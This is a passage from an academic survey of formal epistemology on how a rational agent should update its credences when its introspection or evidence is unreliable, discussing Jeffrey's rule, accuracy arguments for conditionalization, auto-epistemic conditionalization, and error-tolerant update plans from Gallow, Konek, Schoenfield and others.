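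Finally, the agent learns that it did take the drug. Its credence in being anxious stays at 0.066/(0.066 + 0.034) = 0.66, even though its only reason for going above 0.3 was an experience that it now knows is worthless as evidence.

The last column below gives credences that would have let the agent respond properly:

| | Before introspecting | After Jeffrey's rule | Credences that allow for the drug |
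|---|---|---|---|
| Drugged, anxious | 0.03 | 0.066 | 0.03 |
| Drugged, not anxious | 0.07 | 0.034 | 0.07 |
| Not drugged, anxious | 0.27 | 0.594 | 0.63 |
| Not drugged, not anxious | 0.63 | 0.306 | 0.27 |

In both of the later columns, the agent's credence that it is anxious is 0.66. In the last column, this credence returns to 0.03/0.10 = 0.3 if the agent learns that it took the drug. Rigidity fails there, because the agent's credence that it took the drug is now about 0.05 if it supposes that it is anxious and about 0.21 if it supposes that it is not. If you have just felt anxious and then suppose that you are actually calm, it is reasonable to begin suspecting that your introspection is faulty.

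Konek thinks such cases are everywhere, since almost any experience makes us newly sensitive to whether we were in a fit state to have it. If so, the simple version of Jeffrey's rule almost never applies.

An agent that conditionalizes on its verdict can deal with this drug, just as it dealt with jammed introspection. Gallow anticipates this reply and describes another drug, which makes Sabeen an unreliable judge of how colours appear to her. If she conditionalized on "the cube appears red", learning about this drug could not make her doubt that it does appear red. She could conditionalize on "the cube appears to appear red" instead, but we could imagine a drug that makes her an unreliable judge of that too. Gallow argues that anyone who thinks every such starting point is open to doubt can't update only by conditionalization or Jeffrey's rule on those starting points, though he doesn't claim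 that every one is. A defender of the instrument model has to say that the final registration is not open to doubt.

### Putting the drug into the partition

Wagner (2011) argues in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?* that Weisberg applied Jeffrey's rule to a partition for which rigidity clearly fails, and that the problem disappears with an appropriate partition. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, also denies that Weisberg has found a problem for the rule.

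Miller describes a partition that works, made up of every combination of the affected propositions and their negations. Jeffrey had suggested it, for other reasons, for cases where experience affects several propositions at once. The anxious agent would update on all four rows of the table, using the last column as its new weights. The rule still can't make any one of these rows depend on a proposition that was irrelevant to it before. But "anxious" and "drugged" now each cover two rows instead of being cells of the partition, so the new weights can make one relevant to the other.

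This shows that Jeffrey's rule is consistent with the agent's losing confidence when it learns of the drug. But it also makes the input problem worse, as Miller more or less admits, because most of what is interesting about the loss of confidence now happens before the rule applies. The rule needs 0.03, 0.07, 0.63 and 0.27 as inputs, and it is hard to believe that the agent gets all four from a feeling of anxiety, when two of them concern a drug it may not have been thinking of. The partition also has to include everything that could discredit the agent's introspection. With ten such independent possibilities instead of one, it would have 2,048 cells.

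### Evidence that depends on a background theory

Gallow wants the rule itself to make the drug relevant. He thinks that what an experience gives you can depend on which background theory is true. If the agent is undrugged, its evidence is that it is anxious. If it is drugged, it has no evidence on the matter. It should therefore conditionalize separately within each theory, and combine the results using its old credences in the theories:

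p_new(A) = p_old(A | t1 and e1) × p_old(t1) + ... + p_old(A | tn and en) × p_old(tn)

Here each t is a background theory and each e is the evidence the experience provides if that theory is true. The anxious agent's credence becomes 1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.93, and returns to 0.3 when the agent learns of the drug. In Gallow's own example, Sabeen is 90% confident that the lighting is normal. Her credence that the cube is red rises from 0.5 to 0.95, and falls back to 0.5 when she notices the trick light.

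Conditionalizing instead on the statement "if I am not drugged, I am anxious" would rule out only the possibility of being undrugged and calm, so the agent's credence that it took the drug would rise from 0.1 to 0.27 for no good reason. Gallow shows that updating this way can lose an agent money. If Sabeen does it, her credence in normal lighting falls from 9/10 to 9/11 whichever colour she sees. A bookie who knows this can sell her a $110 bet on normal lighting for $99 beforehand and buy it back for $90 afterwards. Under Gallow's rule her credence stays at 9/10, so she avoids this Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss.

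Under this rule, an agent that reaches 0.93 is still certain that it is either drugged or anxious. Anyone who thinks introspection never makes anything certain will object to that certainty and will also find 0.93 too high. To reach 0.66 with only these two theories, the agent would have to begin barely 51% confident that it was undrugged. It could add theories on which introspection is only partly reliable, but it would then have to determine what its evidence is under each one.

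Miller objects that the rule never changes the agent's confidence in the background theories. If the drug tended to make people anxious, feeling anxious should raise the agent's credence that it had taken the drug, but the rule keeps that credence at 0.1. Gallow recognizes this problem and amends the rule to raise or lower the credence in each theory according to how well it predicted the evidence that several theories agree on. He also acknowledges that under the simple rule, the order of two experiences can affect the result. To avoid this, the agent has to keep its initial credences and a record of what every experience provided, then update on the whole record at once.

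Miller also argues that Gallow's simple rule is a special case of Jeffrey's. In our example, it is Jeffrey conditionalization with a weight of 0.9 on "undrugged and anxious" and 0.1 on "drugged". That seems right, but it isn't much of a criticism, because Gallow at least explains where the weights come from, whereas Miller takes them as given by the experience.

### Asking how likely the experience was

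On Konek's account, an agent that has looked inward estimates how likely it was, in each possibility it can distinguish, to have the exact experience it had. It multiplies its old credence in each possibility by the corresponding estimate and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If its estimates match the instrument model's figures for jammed introspection, with the drug in place of the jam, its credence again reaches 0.66 and returns to 0.3 when it learns of the drug.

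Although the arithmetic is the same, Konek's agent needs much less self-knowledge. It doesn't need any credence about the experience before it has it. Nor does it need a description of the experience, since it can think of it simply as "that one". In the official version it doesn't even need to make the estimates consciously, so long as its credences change as if it had. (Konek proves that this is equivalent to a restricted form of superconditioning.)

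In Konek's main example, a train passenger's left arm begins to tingle, and her credence that she is about to have a heart attack jumps from 0.001 to 0.99. Before the tingling, her credence that she has been leaning on her elbow for an hour is 0.5. She thinks the chance of such an experience is 0.99 if a heart attack is coming. If one isn't coming, she thinks the chance is 0.1 if she has been leaning on her elbow and 0.01 if she hasn't. By Konek's rule, her credence in a heart attack should rise to only about 0.018, then fall to about 0.010 when a stranger tells her that she has been leaning on her elbow. Unlike Jeffrey's rule, Konek's can both correct the initial jump and take the elbow into account.

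The two rules agree if the experience is equally likely in every possibility within each cell, and its chances in different cells match the shift in the agent's odds. The scrambling drug breaks the first condition because, within the cell where the agent is anxious, the experience is more likely if the agent is undrugged.

Konek also gives an accuracy argument for the rule. If an agent's credences over time violate it, some sequence of credences that satisfies it has higher expected accuracy under every possible chance function. The argument requires only that the agent's estimates be consistent with one another and with what the agent knows about chances. Because the agent makes these estimates after the experience, a panicking agent could defend almost any credence by choosing estimates that support it. Konek accepts this and regards making good estimates as a skill. This is still an improvement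 on Jeffrey, because it is clearer what it takes to be good at estimating chances than at choosing weights.

Schwarz tries to determine the weights without requiring the agent to have any beliefs about its experience. In *Imaginary Foundations* (2018), he considers an agent with an imperfect temperature sensor and extends its credences to artificial propositions, which he calls "imaginary". Each state of the sensor makes the agent certain of one of these propositions. Its credences about the temperature then change as Jeffrey's rule requires, and the weights depend on how it previously connected that proposition with different temperatures.

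For the anxious agent, we could introduce an imaginary proposition that has a probability of 0.9 if the agent is anxious and 0.2 if it is not. Becoming certain of this proposition would move the agent's credence in being anxious to 0.66. If the proposition makes no claim about the agent's mind, a drug cannot make it false, which offers a reply to Gallow's challenge about starting points. But the agent still needs sensible credences linking the proposition to anxiety and to the drug, and it is unclear what, other than how the sensor in fact behaves, could make 0.9 correct for a proposition with no subject matter. Schwarz hopes that his update maximizes expected accuracy among those available to an agent with imperfect sensors, but says he has no proof, partly because he doesn't know how to specify which updates are available.

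### How much is a seeming worth?

Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio test both conditionalization and Jeffrey's rule on how things seem to a subject. Their target is phenomenal conservatism, the view that if something seems true to you, you thereby have enough justification to believe it, unless something defeats that justification. They take this view to require that a seeming raise the probability of its content above 0.5.

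Conditionalizing on "it seems that p" often fails to do this. Suppose two sticks seem to you exactly equal in length. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio put the prior probability of an exact match at 1 in 100,000, and the probability that the sticks are close but not equal at 1 in 100. They generously allow an even chance that you judge length perfectly. If you don't, sticks that are merely close will seem equal a tenth of the time. The probability of an exact match, given that the sticks seem equal, is then only about 2%. It is this low because near-matches are so much more common than matches that they account for most of the cases in which sticks seem equal, not because anything has defeated the seeming.

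Suppose it seems to you that there are no seemings. Conditionalizing on the fact that it seems this way gives probability zero to the proposition that there are no seemings.

Jeffrey's rule gives similar results if the partition is about how things seem. Suppose you have an experience of the third of five very similar shades of red. You can't fully distinguish it from the others, so your credence that you seem to see the third shade rises only to 0.5. Even if such experiences are usually right, your credence that the object is that shade may not get above 0.5.

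The results change if the partition is about the world. On what Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio call the "oomph view", having a seeming can raise your credence more than learning that you have it. You might be 90% confident that an object is red on the supposition that it seems red, but become 95% confident when you look. They consider this the most promising probabilistic version of phenomenal conservatism. It could explain why you may trust your own impression of who won a horse race over a friend's, even if you don't think you are the better judge.

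They reject it because it ignores base rates. Suppose there are 100,000 paintings in the world, and someone tells you that the next one you see will seem to you the most beautiful of all. Even if such impressions are highly reliable, with a hit rate of 0.999 and a false-alarm rate of 0.001, you should be less than 1% confident that the painting really is the most beautiful. Then you open your eyes, the painting does seem the most beautiful, and on this view your confidence rises above 50%. Jeffrey's rule allows this because it doesn't require your new confidence to match what you previously thought such an impression would justify.

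The anxious agent could make the same mistake. If it thinks beforehand that feeling anxious would justify a credence of 0.66, it needs some reason to go to 0.9 when it does feel anxious. Jeffrey's rule permits either number, so the agent has to defend 0.66 by appealing to its prior credence and its estimates of how often introspection is right, the same inputs that produced 0.66 in the instrument model.

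## Conditionalizing on the evidence or on the fact of having it

The anxious agent has an accuracy-based reason to settle on 0.66 rather than 0.9. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved in 2006 that an agent planning how to respond to an experiment should expect conditionalization to bring its credences closer to the truth than any other plan would. Their proof assumes the propositions the agent might learn form a partition. If those propositions can overlap, "conditionalize on E" and "conditionalize on having learned E" are different rules, and philosophers disagree about which one is rational.

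### Greaves and Wallace's theorem

Suppose an agent is about to perform an experiment whose possible results E1, ..., En form a partition. An update plan assigns a full set of credences to each result, and the agent will adopt the set assigned to the result it learns. To find the plan's expected accuracy, the agent scores the accuracy of the credences the plan would give it in each possible state of the world, then averages the scores, weighted by its present credences.

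The measure of accuracy must be strictly proper, meaning that an agent with coherent credences always expects them to be more accurate than any others it could adopt. Squared error has this property. If an agent's credence in being anxious is 0.66, it expects a credence of x to have a squared error of 0.66 × (1 − x)² + 0.34 × x². The expected error is about 0.28 when x is 0.9 and reaches its minimum, about 0.22, when x is 0.66.

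According to the theorem, as presented in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization* (Nielsen 2021), a plan has the highest expected accuracy if and only if it is a plan to conditionalize on whichever result the agent learns. The credences the agent plans for E1 matter only in the states where E1 is true, so they contribute p(E1) multiplied by the accuracy that an agent with the credences p(· | E1) would expect them to have. By strict propriety, that expected accuracy is highest only when the planned credences are p(· | E1). The same reasoning applies to every other result, except that any response to a result with a credence of 0 does equally well.

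The anxious agent's two possible verdicts form a partition, so the theorem applies. Conditionalizing on the verdict gave the agent an expected error of about 0.12, and no other plan for responding to the verdict could give a lower one.

Nielsen points out that failing to conditionalize is like choosing an option with lower expected utility. That seems unreasonable, but it isn't inconsistent, since the option might still turn out better. In 2020 R. A. Briggs and Richard Pettigrew therefore looked for a stronger argument, that whenever someone doesn't plan to conditionalize, some alternative to their credences and plan is more accurate in every possible world. Nielsen corrects part of their theorem and simplifies the proof, but he also assumes a partition, which he admits isn't really defensible.

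### Dropping the partition

In an example from Schoenfield, you turn on the radio and might learn that it is raining in Singapore, and nothing else. It could also be raining there without your learning it. You might say that you really learn that the radio is reporting rain, but the radio could be doing that while you hear only static. You could then say that you learn that you seem to hear a report of rain, but Schoenfield replies that you can also miss features of your own experience, such as the reporter's British accent.

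To save the partition in this way, every rational agent would have to be certain beforehand that it will learn only propositions about its own experience, and that it will learn every true one it could learn. Small children seem to learn about the world before they have the concepts to learn about their experience. An agent that doubts its introspection has a more direct reason not to be certain of both claims.

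Schoenfield's generalization relies on the fact that the propositions about *what the agent learned* form a partition even when the propositions it might learn do not, because exactly one proposition is the strongest thing it learned. (If it learned nothing, we can say that it learned a tautology.) An agent that follows an update plan adopts the credences the plan prescribes for E exactly when E is the strongest thing it learned, that is, when L(E) is true. The plan's expected accuracy is therefore a sum of contributions from L(E1), L(E2) and so on. This sum has the same form as Greaves and Wallace's, so by their theorem the plan with the highest expected accuracy adopts p(· | L(E)) on learning E.

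The two rules differ in the following introspective case. An agent has a prior credence of 0.3 that it is anxious. If it is anxious, it notices this with probability 0.6. Otherwise it notices nothing. It never mistakes calm for anxiety.

| What the agent learns | Probability | Credence in being anxious, conditionalizing on E | Credence in being anxious, conditionalizing on L(E) |
|---|---|---|---|
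| That it is anxious | 0.18 | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

If the agent learns nothing, conditionalizing on what it learned leaves its credence that it is anxious at 0.3. Conditionalizing on the fact that it learned nothing lowers this credence to 0.12/0.82, or about 0.15, because the agent would probably have noticed being anxious. The expected error is about 0.12 under the first rule and 0.10 under the second.

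Conditionalizing on L(E) is called auto-epistemic conditionalization. In *Just as Planned* (2023), Zendejas Medina reports that Matthias Hild had already used Dutch books to argue for it in 1998, and that Nilanjan Das proved a result like Schoenfield's in 2019 for agents that update their initial credences each time on all the evidence they then have. So an agent that remembers all its past evidence still faces the problem.

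### Knowing that one knows

If rational updates are the ones that maximize expected accuracy, then an agent that learns P is rationally required to be certain that it learned P. Schoenfield compares this to the KK principle, that anyone who knows something is in a position to know that they know it. KK can be applied repeatedly, so that you also know that you know that you know. Schoenfield's principle is weaker in this respect, because it applies only to what the agent learns from outside, and the agent uses reasoning to become certain that it learned P.

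The conclusion still holds if evidence is always transparent, because P and L(P) are then equivalent and an agent that conditionalizes on P becomes certain of both.

The problem remains even if rational credences depend on something other than the proposition learned, such as what the agent's experience is like. The possible kinds of experience also form a partition, so by the same theorem the agent should conditionalize on the kind it is having. Even if experience shifts credences directly, as Jeffrey thought, the response with the highest expected accuracy is to conditionalize on the proposition that those shifts occurred, not to follow Jeffrey's rule. Schoenfield concludes that, whatever facts determine which credences are rational, a rational agent must be certain of them exactly when they hold. She leaves open whether to accept this or to deny that rational updating maximizes expected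 accuracy.

In 2014 Aaron Bronfman suggested comparing only the plans that an agent can competently carry out. Schoenfield responds that Greaves and Wallace were describing an ideal processor of information. If we can expect such a processor to conditionalize on P, we can also expect it to put an L in front of P and conditionalize on L(P), the proposition that it learned P. This seems right if we treat updating as an automatic operation on whatever information comes in. It is less clear what entitles the agent to be certain of L(P) when P is compatible with its having learned something else.

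Part of this disagreement is about the word "evidence". Gallow distinguishes what experience teaches you from what it is rational for you to be certain of as a result. Hild and Schoenfield allow the possible lessons to overlap. But if you should always become certain of which lesson you received, then the propositions you might rationally become certain of form a partition. So in Gallow's second sense of "evidence", auto-epistemic conditionalization is ordinary conditionalization for internalists.

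### The unmarked clock

Timothy Williamson's best-known example against internalism involves a distant clock with an unmarked face. You glance at it and can tell roughly where the hand is pointing. As Gallow describes the case, you learn that the hand lies in some interval, but this interval never ends exactly where the hand is.

Suppose, to simplify, that the hand points at one of twelve positions, which you consider equally likely. You learn only that it is within one position of wherever it actually is. If it points at 12, you learn that it is at 11, 12 or 1. If it points at 1, you learn that it is at 12, 1 or 2.

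Say the hand points at 12. Conditionalizing on what you learned gives you a credence of 1/3 in each of 11, 12 and 1. You are then unsure what you learned, since you would have learned something different if the hand had been at 11 or 1. Your evidence rules out position 2, but for all you know the hand is at 1, in which case your evidence would not rule out 2. So you have evidence that the hand isn't at 2, without having evidence that you have that evidence. Gallow notes that Salow and Robert Stalnaker avoid this result by rejecting the assumption that you have learned how the interval relates to the hand.

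Under auto-epistemic conditionalization, you should instead become certain that the hand is at 12, because you would have learned exactly "11, 12 or 1" only if it were there. But your eyesight isn't good enough to tell 12 from the positions next to it.

If you try to follow the rule, you may therefore become certain of the wrong position. We can measure your error by adding up the squared differences over all twelve positions. Certainty has an error of 0 if the position is right and 2 if it is wrong. An even spread over three positions that include the right one has an error of 2/3. The error is still 2/3 if you slip by one position and spread your credence over 12, 1 and 2, so small mistakes do less harm under the more cautious rule. Attempted certainty has a lower expected error only if you pick the exact position more than two-thirds of the time. If you were equally likely to pick any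 of the three, its expected error would be 4/3.

This doesn't refute Schoenfield's theorem, which compares plans by their results when an agent follows them correctly. But it does show how much the theorem assumes about the agent. (Gallow works out which plan is best for an agent that allows for its slips.)

An internalist can reply that you learn more than where the hand might be. Gallow considers a game in which you look under one of three cups to find a ball. You might learn that it isn't under cup 1, or that it isn't under cup 2, and these are compatible. But the internalist says that you also learn how your credences have changed, and that this introspective evidence restores the partition. In the clock case, you would know that the hand was at 12 because you would find yourself equally confident in 11, 12 and 1.

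An agent that doubts its introspection can't rely on this reply, because it may be wrong about how its credences have changed. It is also hard to believe that people could read a distant clock more precisely by examining how confident they are.

### Carrying out the plan for E

Zendejas Medina gives another example in which an agent's evidence leaves open what that evidence is. You are about to open your eyes. In the good case, you see your hand and learn that you have one. In the bad case, a demon creates the illusion of a hand, and you learn only that you have an experience as of a hand. If you conditionalize on that, you remain unsure which case you are in. If you use auto-epistemic conditionalization instead, you become certain that a demon is deceiving you, because only in the bad case is that all you learn.

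Zendejas Medina thinks we can avoid this conclusion without giving up on accuracy. In Greaves and Wallace's argument, the agent first finds the best plan and then, after learning something, carries it out. Zendejas Medina calls the requirement to carry out the plan plan coherence. It can't apply to every plan, because the most accurate plan would be to believe every truth and no falsehood, and nobody has to carry that out. So we need to say which plans an agent is committed to carrying out.

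An agent that learns E might be required to carry out its best plan for the case where E is true, or its best plan for the case where it has learned E. These requirements are equivalent if the possible pieces of evidence form a partition, so earlier arguments didn't need to distinguish them. Schoenfield's result leads to auto-epistemic conditionalization only under the second requirement.

Zendejas Medina defends conditionalizing on the evidence itself with a poker example. Before the next card is dealt, you rightly conclude that you should raise if you are ahead. The card puts you ahead, but you can't see the other players' cards, and their behaviour suggests that you are losing. You aren't required to carry out your plan to raise, because you haven't learned that you are ahead. Likewise, the demon's victim has learned that it looks as if she has a hand, but not that this is all she learned,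 so she need not carry out her plan for learning only that.

He derives his account from two principles. The first is that your preferences between plans for a condition change only if you learn something that rules out a way for that condition to be true. Learning E rules out no way for E to be true, so your best plan for E remains best. The second is that you carry out your preferred plan for a condition if your evidence entails that condition. When you learn E, this principle applies to your plans for E, but it applies to your plans for L(E) only if E entails L(E).

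If you compare plans for what to believe on learning E by their expected accuracy supposing that E is true, strict propriety implies that the best plan is to adopt your old credences conditional on E. Zendejas Medina concludes that you should conditionalize on E when you learn it, whether or not E settles what you learned.

He offers a second argument that doesn't depend on accuracy. Suppose your credence in A given E is 0.7, but your credence in A would be only 0.5 after learning E. Consider a bet that costs 50 cents and pays a dollar if A is true. Before learning E, you strictly prefer to take the bet, rather than decline it, if E is true. After learning E, and nothing else that could change your mind, you are indifferent, which conflicts with your earlier preference.

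One might resist the accuracy argument because it scores a plan in some cases where the agent wouldn't carry it out. An example is the agent that sometimes notices its anxiety. If it notices nothing, its evidence is the tautology, and its best plan for the tautology is to keep its credence at 0.3. That is how often it is anxious across all cases, including the 18% in which it notices its anxiety and becomes certain of it. In the cases where it keeps a credence of 0.3, it is anxious only about 15% of the time.

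Zendejas Medina would say that the agent can't use this fact without learning that it noticed nothing. He sees the two approaches as answering different questions, one about how to respond to E's being true and the other about how to respond to having learned E. He prefers the first because credences should match what the evidence supports, and "it is raining" doesn't support "I have evidence about the weather". This is a good account of evidential support, but it doesn't explain why an agent that cares only about accuracy should prefer the less accurate rule.

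### A disposition instead of a plan

Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, a draft for the Aristotelian Society, agrees with much of Zendejas Medina's view but thinks conditionalization is a bad plan. We usually judge a plan by what will happen if we carry it out. Suppose you plan to believe that Horowitz's new pet is green if you learn that it is a lizard. You will carry out this plan only if you learn this, so you should judge the plan by the cases in which you do. This reasoning leads to auto-epistemic conditionalization.

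Horowitz argues that it has a further consequence. Carrying out the plan requires adopting the belief, so you should also take into account that you have adopted it. Suppose she is choosing between a red salamander and a spotted one, and will buy whichever you believe she bought. If you are undecided, she will toss a coin. When you learn that her pet is a salamander, it seems rational to be 50% confident that it is red. But a plan to be certain that it is red would guarantee perfect accuracy, because your certainty would make her buy the red one.

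Horowitz takes such results as a reason not to defend conditionalization as a plan. A defender of auto-epistemic conditionalization could reply that this case is unusual because the belief makes itself true. Learning about the weather in Singapore doesn't normally change the weather there. So one can take account of what the agent will have learned without also choosing beliefs for their effects on the world.

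Horowitz defends the *disposition* to conditionalize. We don't have to judge a disposition from the point of view of someone planning ahead. Suppose two people are confident beforehand that the pet is green if it is a lizard. On learning that it is a lizard, one becomes confident that it is green and the other that it is blue. The first responds better, because her new belief fits what she already thought.

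It is harder to explain why an agent who conditionalizes on E does better than one disposed to conditionalize on everything that will be true when she updates, including that she has learned E. Horowitz acknowledges that the second agent would be more accurate, but answers that we expect people to respond only to what they have learned. As it stands, this answer comes close to assuming that conditionalizing on E is correct, since the second agent also responds to learning E. Horowitz leaves the details of how to evaluate dispositions for later work.

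One advantage of the switch to dispositions is that an agent with poor introspection can conditionalize on E without first identifying E as what it learned, just as a thermostat can respond to the temperature without representing its own readings. The agent may then be unable to tell whether it updated correctly, but externalists accept that.

Horowitz and Zendejas Medina also disagree about what agents should prefer. Zendejas Medina thinks a rational agent prefers the plan to conditionalize on E to any other plan for E, whereas Horowitz thinks we should often prefer to update on more than E. She cites Alexander Meehan and Snow Zhang's *Bayes Is Back* (2025) for a more complicated argument that we should sometimes prefer not to conditionalize. If that argument succeeds, it bears directly on Zendejas Medina's premise about preferences, but it need not undermine Horowitz's view, since she denies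 that a good disposition has to look best in advance.

### Fishing for compliments

Suppose you want to believe that your colleagues like you, whether or not they do. In *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, Salow argues that you can't acquire this belief through an honest inquiry that you expect to favour the answer you want. He sets aside tricks that exploit forgetfulness or bad reasoning.

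Derek Parfit thought that someone trying to believe in God could make progress by reading books by believers and avoiding those by atheists. Salow replies that this doesn't work if you take account of how you selected your evidence. A juror knows that the prosecution will present only incriminating facts. Hearing such facts should make her more confident of guilt only if they are more damning than she expected, and they might well be less damning. Similarly, a believer's book might be less convincing than you expected.

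But people can bias their inquiries if they conditionalize on evidence that doesn't settle what their evidence is. Gallow uses three cups to present Salow's recipe for doing this. Your credence that you are popular is 1/3. You ask a friend who knows the truth to hide a ball under cup 2 if you are popular, and otherwise to toss a coin and hide it under cup 1 or cup 3. The friend then shows you an empty cup, but never cup 2.

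If you learn only that cup 1 is empty and conditionalize on that, the ball is equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 3, and your credence that you are popular rises to 1/2. The same happens if you learn that cup 3 is empty. You can repeat the game and raise your credence to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9, whether or not you are popular.

Auto-epistemic conditionalization prevents this. If the ball is under cup 2, the other two cups are empty, and your friend shows you cup 1 half the time. If the ball is under cup 3, your friend has to show you cup 1. Conditionalizing on having learned that cup 1 is empty therefore leaves your credence that the ball is under cup 2 at 1/3.

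An externalist could object that you can surely tell which cup your friend showed you, so you would learn more than that the cup is empty, and the trick would fail. Gallow anticipates this objection and finds it implausible that an externalist who allows overlapping evidence in similar games could rule out the overlap here. The objection still has some force, because it is especially easy to know what you have learned when you see an empty cup.

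The externalist has less room to object to the clock example. You ask your friend to set the hand to 12 if you are popular, and otherwise to toss a coin and set it to 11 or 1. If you are popular, you learn that the hand is at 11, 12 or 1, which you already knew, so your credence that you are popular stays at 1/3. If you are unpopular and the hand is at, say, 11, you learn that it is at 10, 11 or 12, which rules out 1 and raises your credence to 1/2. Your credence can't fall, and it rises only if you are unpopular. If you knew your own credences, you would notice the rise and realize that you were unpopular.

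The original clock has no such bias when all twelve positions are equally likely, because your expected future credence in each position is still 1/12. But Salow's objection only requires that you could set up a biased case. Even the agent that sometimes notices its anxiety is biased if it conditionalizes on E. Its present credence in being anxious is 0.3, but its expected future credence is 0.18 × 1 + 0.82 × 0.3, or about 0.43.

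Gallow develops an externalist response from work by Adam Elga, on which you shouldn't simply adopt the credence you expect to have later. You now know that your future self will have conditionalized correctly, but your future self might not know this. You should therefore defer only to the credences your future self would have if told what it had learned. In the game with the cups, those credences are still 1/3.

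Gallow replies that in that game your future self knows that 1/2 is the rational credence for a conditionalizer, whichever cup it saw, so its ignorance of what it learned doesn't seem to matter. This reply works less well for the clock. With the hand at 11, your credence that you are popular is 1/2, but you think the hand might be at 12, in which case the rational credence would be 1/3. Still, the response explains only why you shouldn't trust your future credence, and it doesn't prevent you from setting up the clock so that your credence can only rise.

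Salow takes this to support internalism. He argues that biased inquiry is impossible if and only if your evidence always settles what is and isn't part of it. In a footnote, he allows that one might reject this principle in general, so long as rational agents must always be sure it holds for them and will continue to. An agent that has good reason to doubt its introspection would find this weaker requirement hard to accept too.

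Gallow agrees that an agent must not be able to delude itself in this way, but he rejects conditionalization rather than externalism. He thinks an agent that might misread what it learns from experience should take those possible misreadings into account when choosing how to respond.

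## Choosing an update plan that allows for one's own errors

A person who always leaves the house fifteen minutes later than she plans, and who needs to leave at 10:15, should plan to leave at 10. Planning to leave at 10:15 would be better if she kept to the plan, but she won't. Horowitz uses an example like this to explain a distinction that Schoenfield drew in 2015 between the best plan to follow and the best plan to make. Gallow's proposal for externalists relies on a similar distinction. Under this proposal, an agent that might misread what it has learned from experience should choose the plan with the best expected results, given how likely it is to misapply each part.

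### Following a rule and planning to follow it

The most accurate rule gives every truth a credence of 1 and every falsehood a credence of 0. Isaacs and Russell (2022) call this the truth rule in *Updating Without Evidence*. They imagine a parent who wonders whether her daughter will be cranky this evening and will learn only whether the girl napped. If the parent plans to follow the truth rule, she can only guess. She will be certain of a good mood after a nap and certain of a bad one otherwise, so on some days she will be certain of a falsehood. If she plans instead to conditionalize on whether her daughter napped, she will succeed in following that plan, and she can expect her credences to be more accurate.

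Defenders of conditionalization usually exclude the truth rule by saying it isn't available to the agent. Schultheis (2025) points out in *Accurate Updating* that this causes trouble for externalists. If a rule is available only when you would follow it if you tried, conditionalization isn't always available either, because someone who misreads an unmarked clock will conditionalize on the wrong interval.

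Isaacs and Russell propose considering every rule, including the truth rule, and judging each by the credences that planning to follow it would probably produce. They show that if we considered only rules the agent is sure to follow, the agent could learn nothing from the clock. Wherever the hand is, the agent might do what the rule prescribes for the next position. A rule the agent is sure to follow must therefore prescribe the same credences for neighbouring positions, and so for every position on the dial.

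### Gallow's rule

Gallow explains his version with a parable. You are in a windowless room with a screen and four buttons arranged in a circle. The screen will show a number from 1 to 4, and you will try to press the matching button. Each button gives you a different set of credences, which appear on a display outside, where you can't see them. Your hands shake, so you sometimes press a neighbouring button without noticing. The screen represents what experience teaches you, and the buttons represent the parts of your update plan.

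Gallow thinks button 2 should leave you unsure both what the screen showed and which button you pressed. If it made you certain that the screen showed 2, you would be certain of a falsehood whenever you pressed it by mistake. If it made you certain that you had pressed button 2, you would be right even after a slip. Gallow rejects this too, because your plan has to respond to the screen, and you can't choose which button you will actually press. You can choose only what each button does and which one you try to press.

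To state his rule, let L(f) again mean that f is the strongest thing the agent learned, and let U(e) mean that the agent adopted the credences it had planned for e. For each e, the agent should plan to have this credence in any proposition A:

p_e(A) = p(A | L(f1)) × p(L(f1) | U(e)) + ... + p(A | L(fn)) × p(L(fn) | U(e))

In other words, the agent supposes that it will end up with the credences meant for e, and asks how likely it is to have learned each thing it might have learned from experience. It then averages the credences that each of these would support, weighted by those probabilities.

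Gallow applies the rule to a clock with four equally likely positions. You respond to the correct position 80% of the time and to each of its neighbours 10% of the time. For position 2, you should therefore plan a credence of 0.8 that the hand is at 2, 0.1 that it is at 1 and 0.1 that it is at 3. If we measure error as before, by adding up the squared differences over all the positions, this plan has an expected error of 0.34. The expected error would be 0.40 if you planned to be certain that the hand is at 2, and about 0.67 if you planned to spread your credence evenly over the three positions.

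After carrying out the plan for position 2, you are certain only that the hand isn't at 4. You are just 66% confident that you carried out that plan, so you don't know what your own credences are.

If an agent is certain that it won't slip, L(e) and U(e) are equivalent, and the rule becomes auto-epistemic conditionalization. If it might slip, and it learns from experience which cell of a partition is true, the rule becomes Jeffrey conditionalization with weights derived from the error rates. For example, suppose the agent in the anxiety example learns from experience whether it is anxious, but carries out its plan for "anxious" 90% of the time when it is anxious and 20% of the time when it is not. After it carries out that plan, its credence that it is anxious should be 0.27/0.41, or about 0.66. The instrument model gave the same number but required the agent to be certain which verdict it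 received.

The rule also improves on Gallow's earlier rule for evidence that depends on a background theory, because the earlier rule never changed the agent's confidence in the theory. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a pear tastes sour to you, and an even chance that someone has slipped you a drug that makes your judgements of taste random. If you update as you planned to for a sour pear, you become almost certain under the new rule that you were drugged. Gallow has dropped his earlier amendment for such cases because he now considers it too complicated and poorly motivated.

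His rule always satisfies Reflection, so an agent that uses it can't expect to become more confident that it is popular. In the game with the cups, Gallow supposes that you respond to the wrong cup one time in six, and only when the ball is under cup 2, which leaves the other two empty. Under his rule, your credences after updating on "cup 1 is empty" should then be 1/9 for cup 1, 1/3 for cup 2 and 5/9 for cup 3. Your credence that you are popular therefore stays at 1/3.

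The 1/9 is odd, however, because with these error rates you would never update on "cup 1 is empty" if the ball were under cup 1. The rule doesn't account for this because it averages the chance of a slip over all the cases in which experience taught you the same thing. You would do better to plan a credence of 0 for cup 1 and 2/3 for cup 3, which would still leave your credence that you are popular at 1/3.

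### An old friend or a stranger

Isaacs and Russell attach the error rates directly to states of the world. In what they call a guess model, you have prior credences about which state you are in and about which state you will guess you are in. Your plan assigns a set of credences to each state, and you end up with the credences that it assigns to the state you guess. They prove that the best plan gives each state s the following credence if you guess t:

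probability of being in s and guessing t / total probability of guessing t

This plan has the highest expected accuracy under every strictly proper measure.

In their most relevant example, introspection fails. You are in a café waiting for a friend you haven't seen for years. The next person to come in is equally likely to be your friend or a similar-looking stranger. You always recognize your friend. If a stranger comes in, you can't tell who it is, and half the time you respond as you would to your friend.

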